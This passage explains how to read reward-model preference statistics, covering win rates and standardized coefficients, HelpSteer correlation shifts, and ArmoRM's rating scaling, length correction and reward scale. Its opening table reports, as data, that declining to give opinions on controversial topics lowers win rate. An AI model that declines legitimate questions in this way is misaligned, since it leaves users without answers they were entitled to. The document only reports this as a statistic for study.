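| Feature of the response | Change in win rate | How often it occurs | Estimated standardized coefficient |
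|---|---|---|---|
| Declines to give opinions on controversial topics | −14% | 20% | −0.13 |
| Answers a question about abortion with substantive information | +11% | 4% | 0.04 |
| Neutral, formal tone | +9% | 10% | 0.06 |
| Asserts definitive opinions | −8% | 23% | −0.08 |

The first feature ranks highest by both win rate and standardized coefficient, but the two measures rank the other three in opposite orders. The win rate better shows how people react when a feature appears. The standardized coefficient is closer to the feature's overall influence on the dataset, and so perhaps on a reward model trained on that dataset.

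Correlations also depend on how much each feature varies. Between *HelpSteer* and *HelpSteer2*, the correlation with helpfulness fell from 0.26 to 0.06 for verbosity and from 0.24 to 0.18 for complexity, which reversed their order. The correlation for coherence fell from 0.63 to 0.50, which *HelpSteer2* links to most of the newer responses being coherent. The drop doesn't mean annotators had become more tolerant of incoherent answers.

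Combining ratings from several datasets requires a common scale. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) describe ArmoRM, a reward model that predicts 19 ratings and combines them. They map every rating scale to the range from 0 to 1, so one point is worth 0.25 on *HelpSteer*'s five-point scale and 0.11 on a scale from 1 to 10. This equalizes the possible range of the ratings but not how much they vary. A small network then uses the prompt to assign each rating a nonnegative coefficient, and the coefficients add up to 1.

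A predicted rating's importance to the reward depends on its spread as well as its coefficient. A coefficient of 0.6 on a rating with a standard deviation of 0.05 contributes 0.03 to the spread of the reward, while a coefficient of 0.4 on a rating with a standard deviation of 0.1 contributes 0.04. The network learns its coefficients from preferences, so it can partly compensate for such differences when it predicts, but a reader comparing the ratings' importance has to multiply each coefficient by the rating's standard deviation.

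ArmoRM also corrects for length. From each predicted rating r_i, Wang and colleagues subtract λ_i times the predicted verbosity, choosing λ_i to make the result uncorrelated with verbosity on a reference dataset. The scale used for verbosity doesn't matter, because doubling it halves λ_i and leaves the corrected rating unchanged. But the correction does depend on the reference data. If the standard deviations were the same in both datasets, the correlations between verbosity and helpfulness in *HelpSteer* and *HelpSteer2* would give penalties that differ by a factor of four.

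ArmoRM's final reward is small because it averages numbers that mostly lie between 0 and 1. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, compared ArmoRM with a Skywork model on the same kinds of response pairs. The average reward difference within a pair was 0.02 to 0.10 for ArmoRM and 4 to 10 for Skywork, although both models preferred the right response in about 94 per cent of a set of test pairs. The training formula explains most of the gap. Wang and colleagues multiply ArmoRM's reward by a learned factor β, which starts at 100, before converting it into a probability. At that starting value, ArmoRM's differences correspond to 2 to 10 on the Bradley–Terry scale, close to Skywork's. Comparing how strongly the two models respond to a feature therefore requires either multiplying ArmoRM's rewards by the final β or dividing each model's effects by the standard deviation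 of its own rewards.
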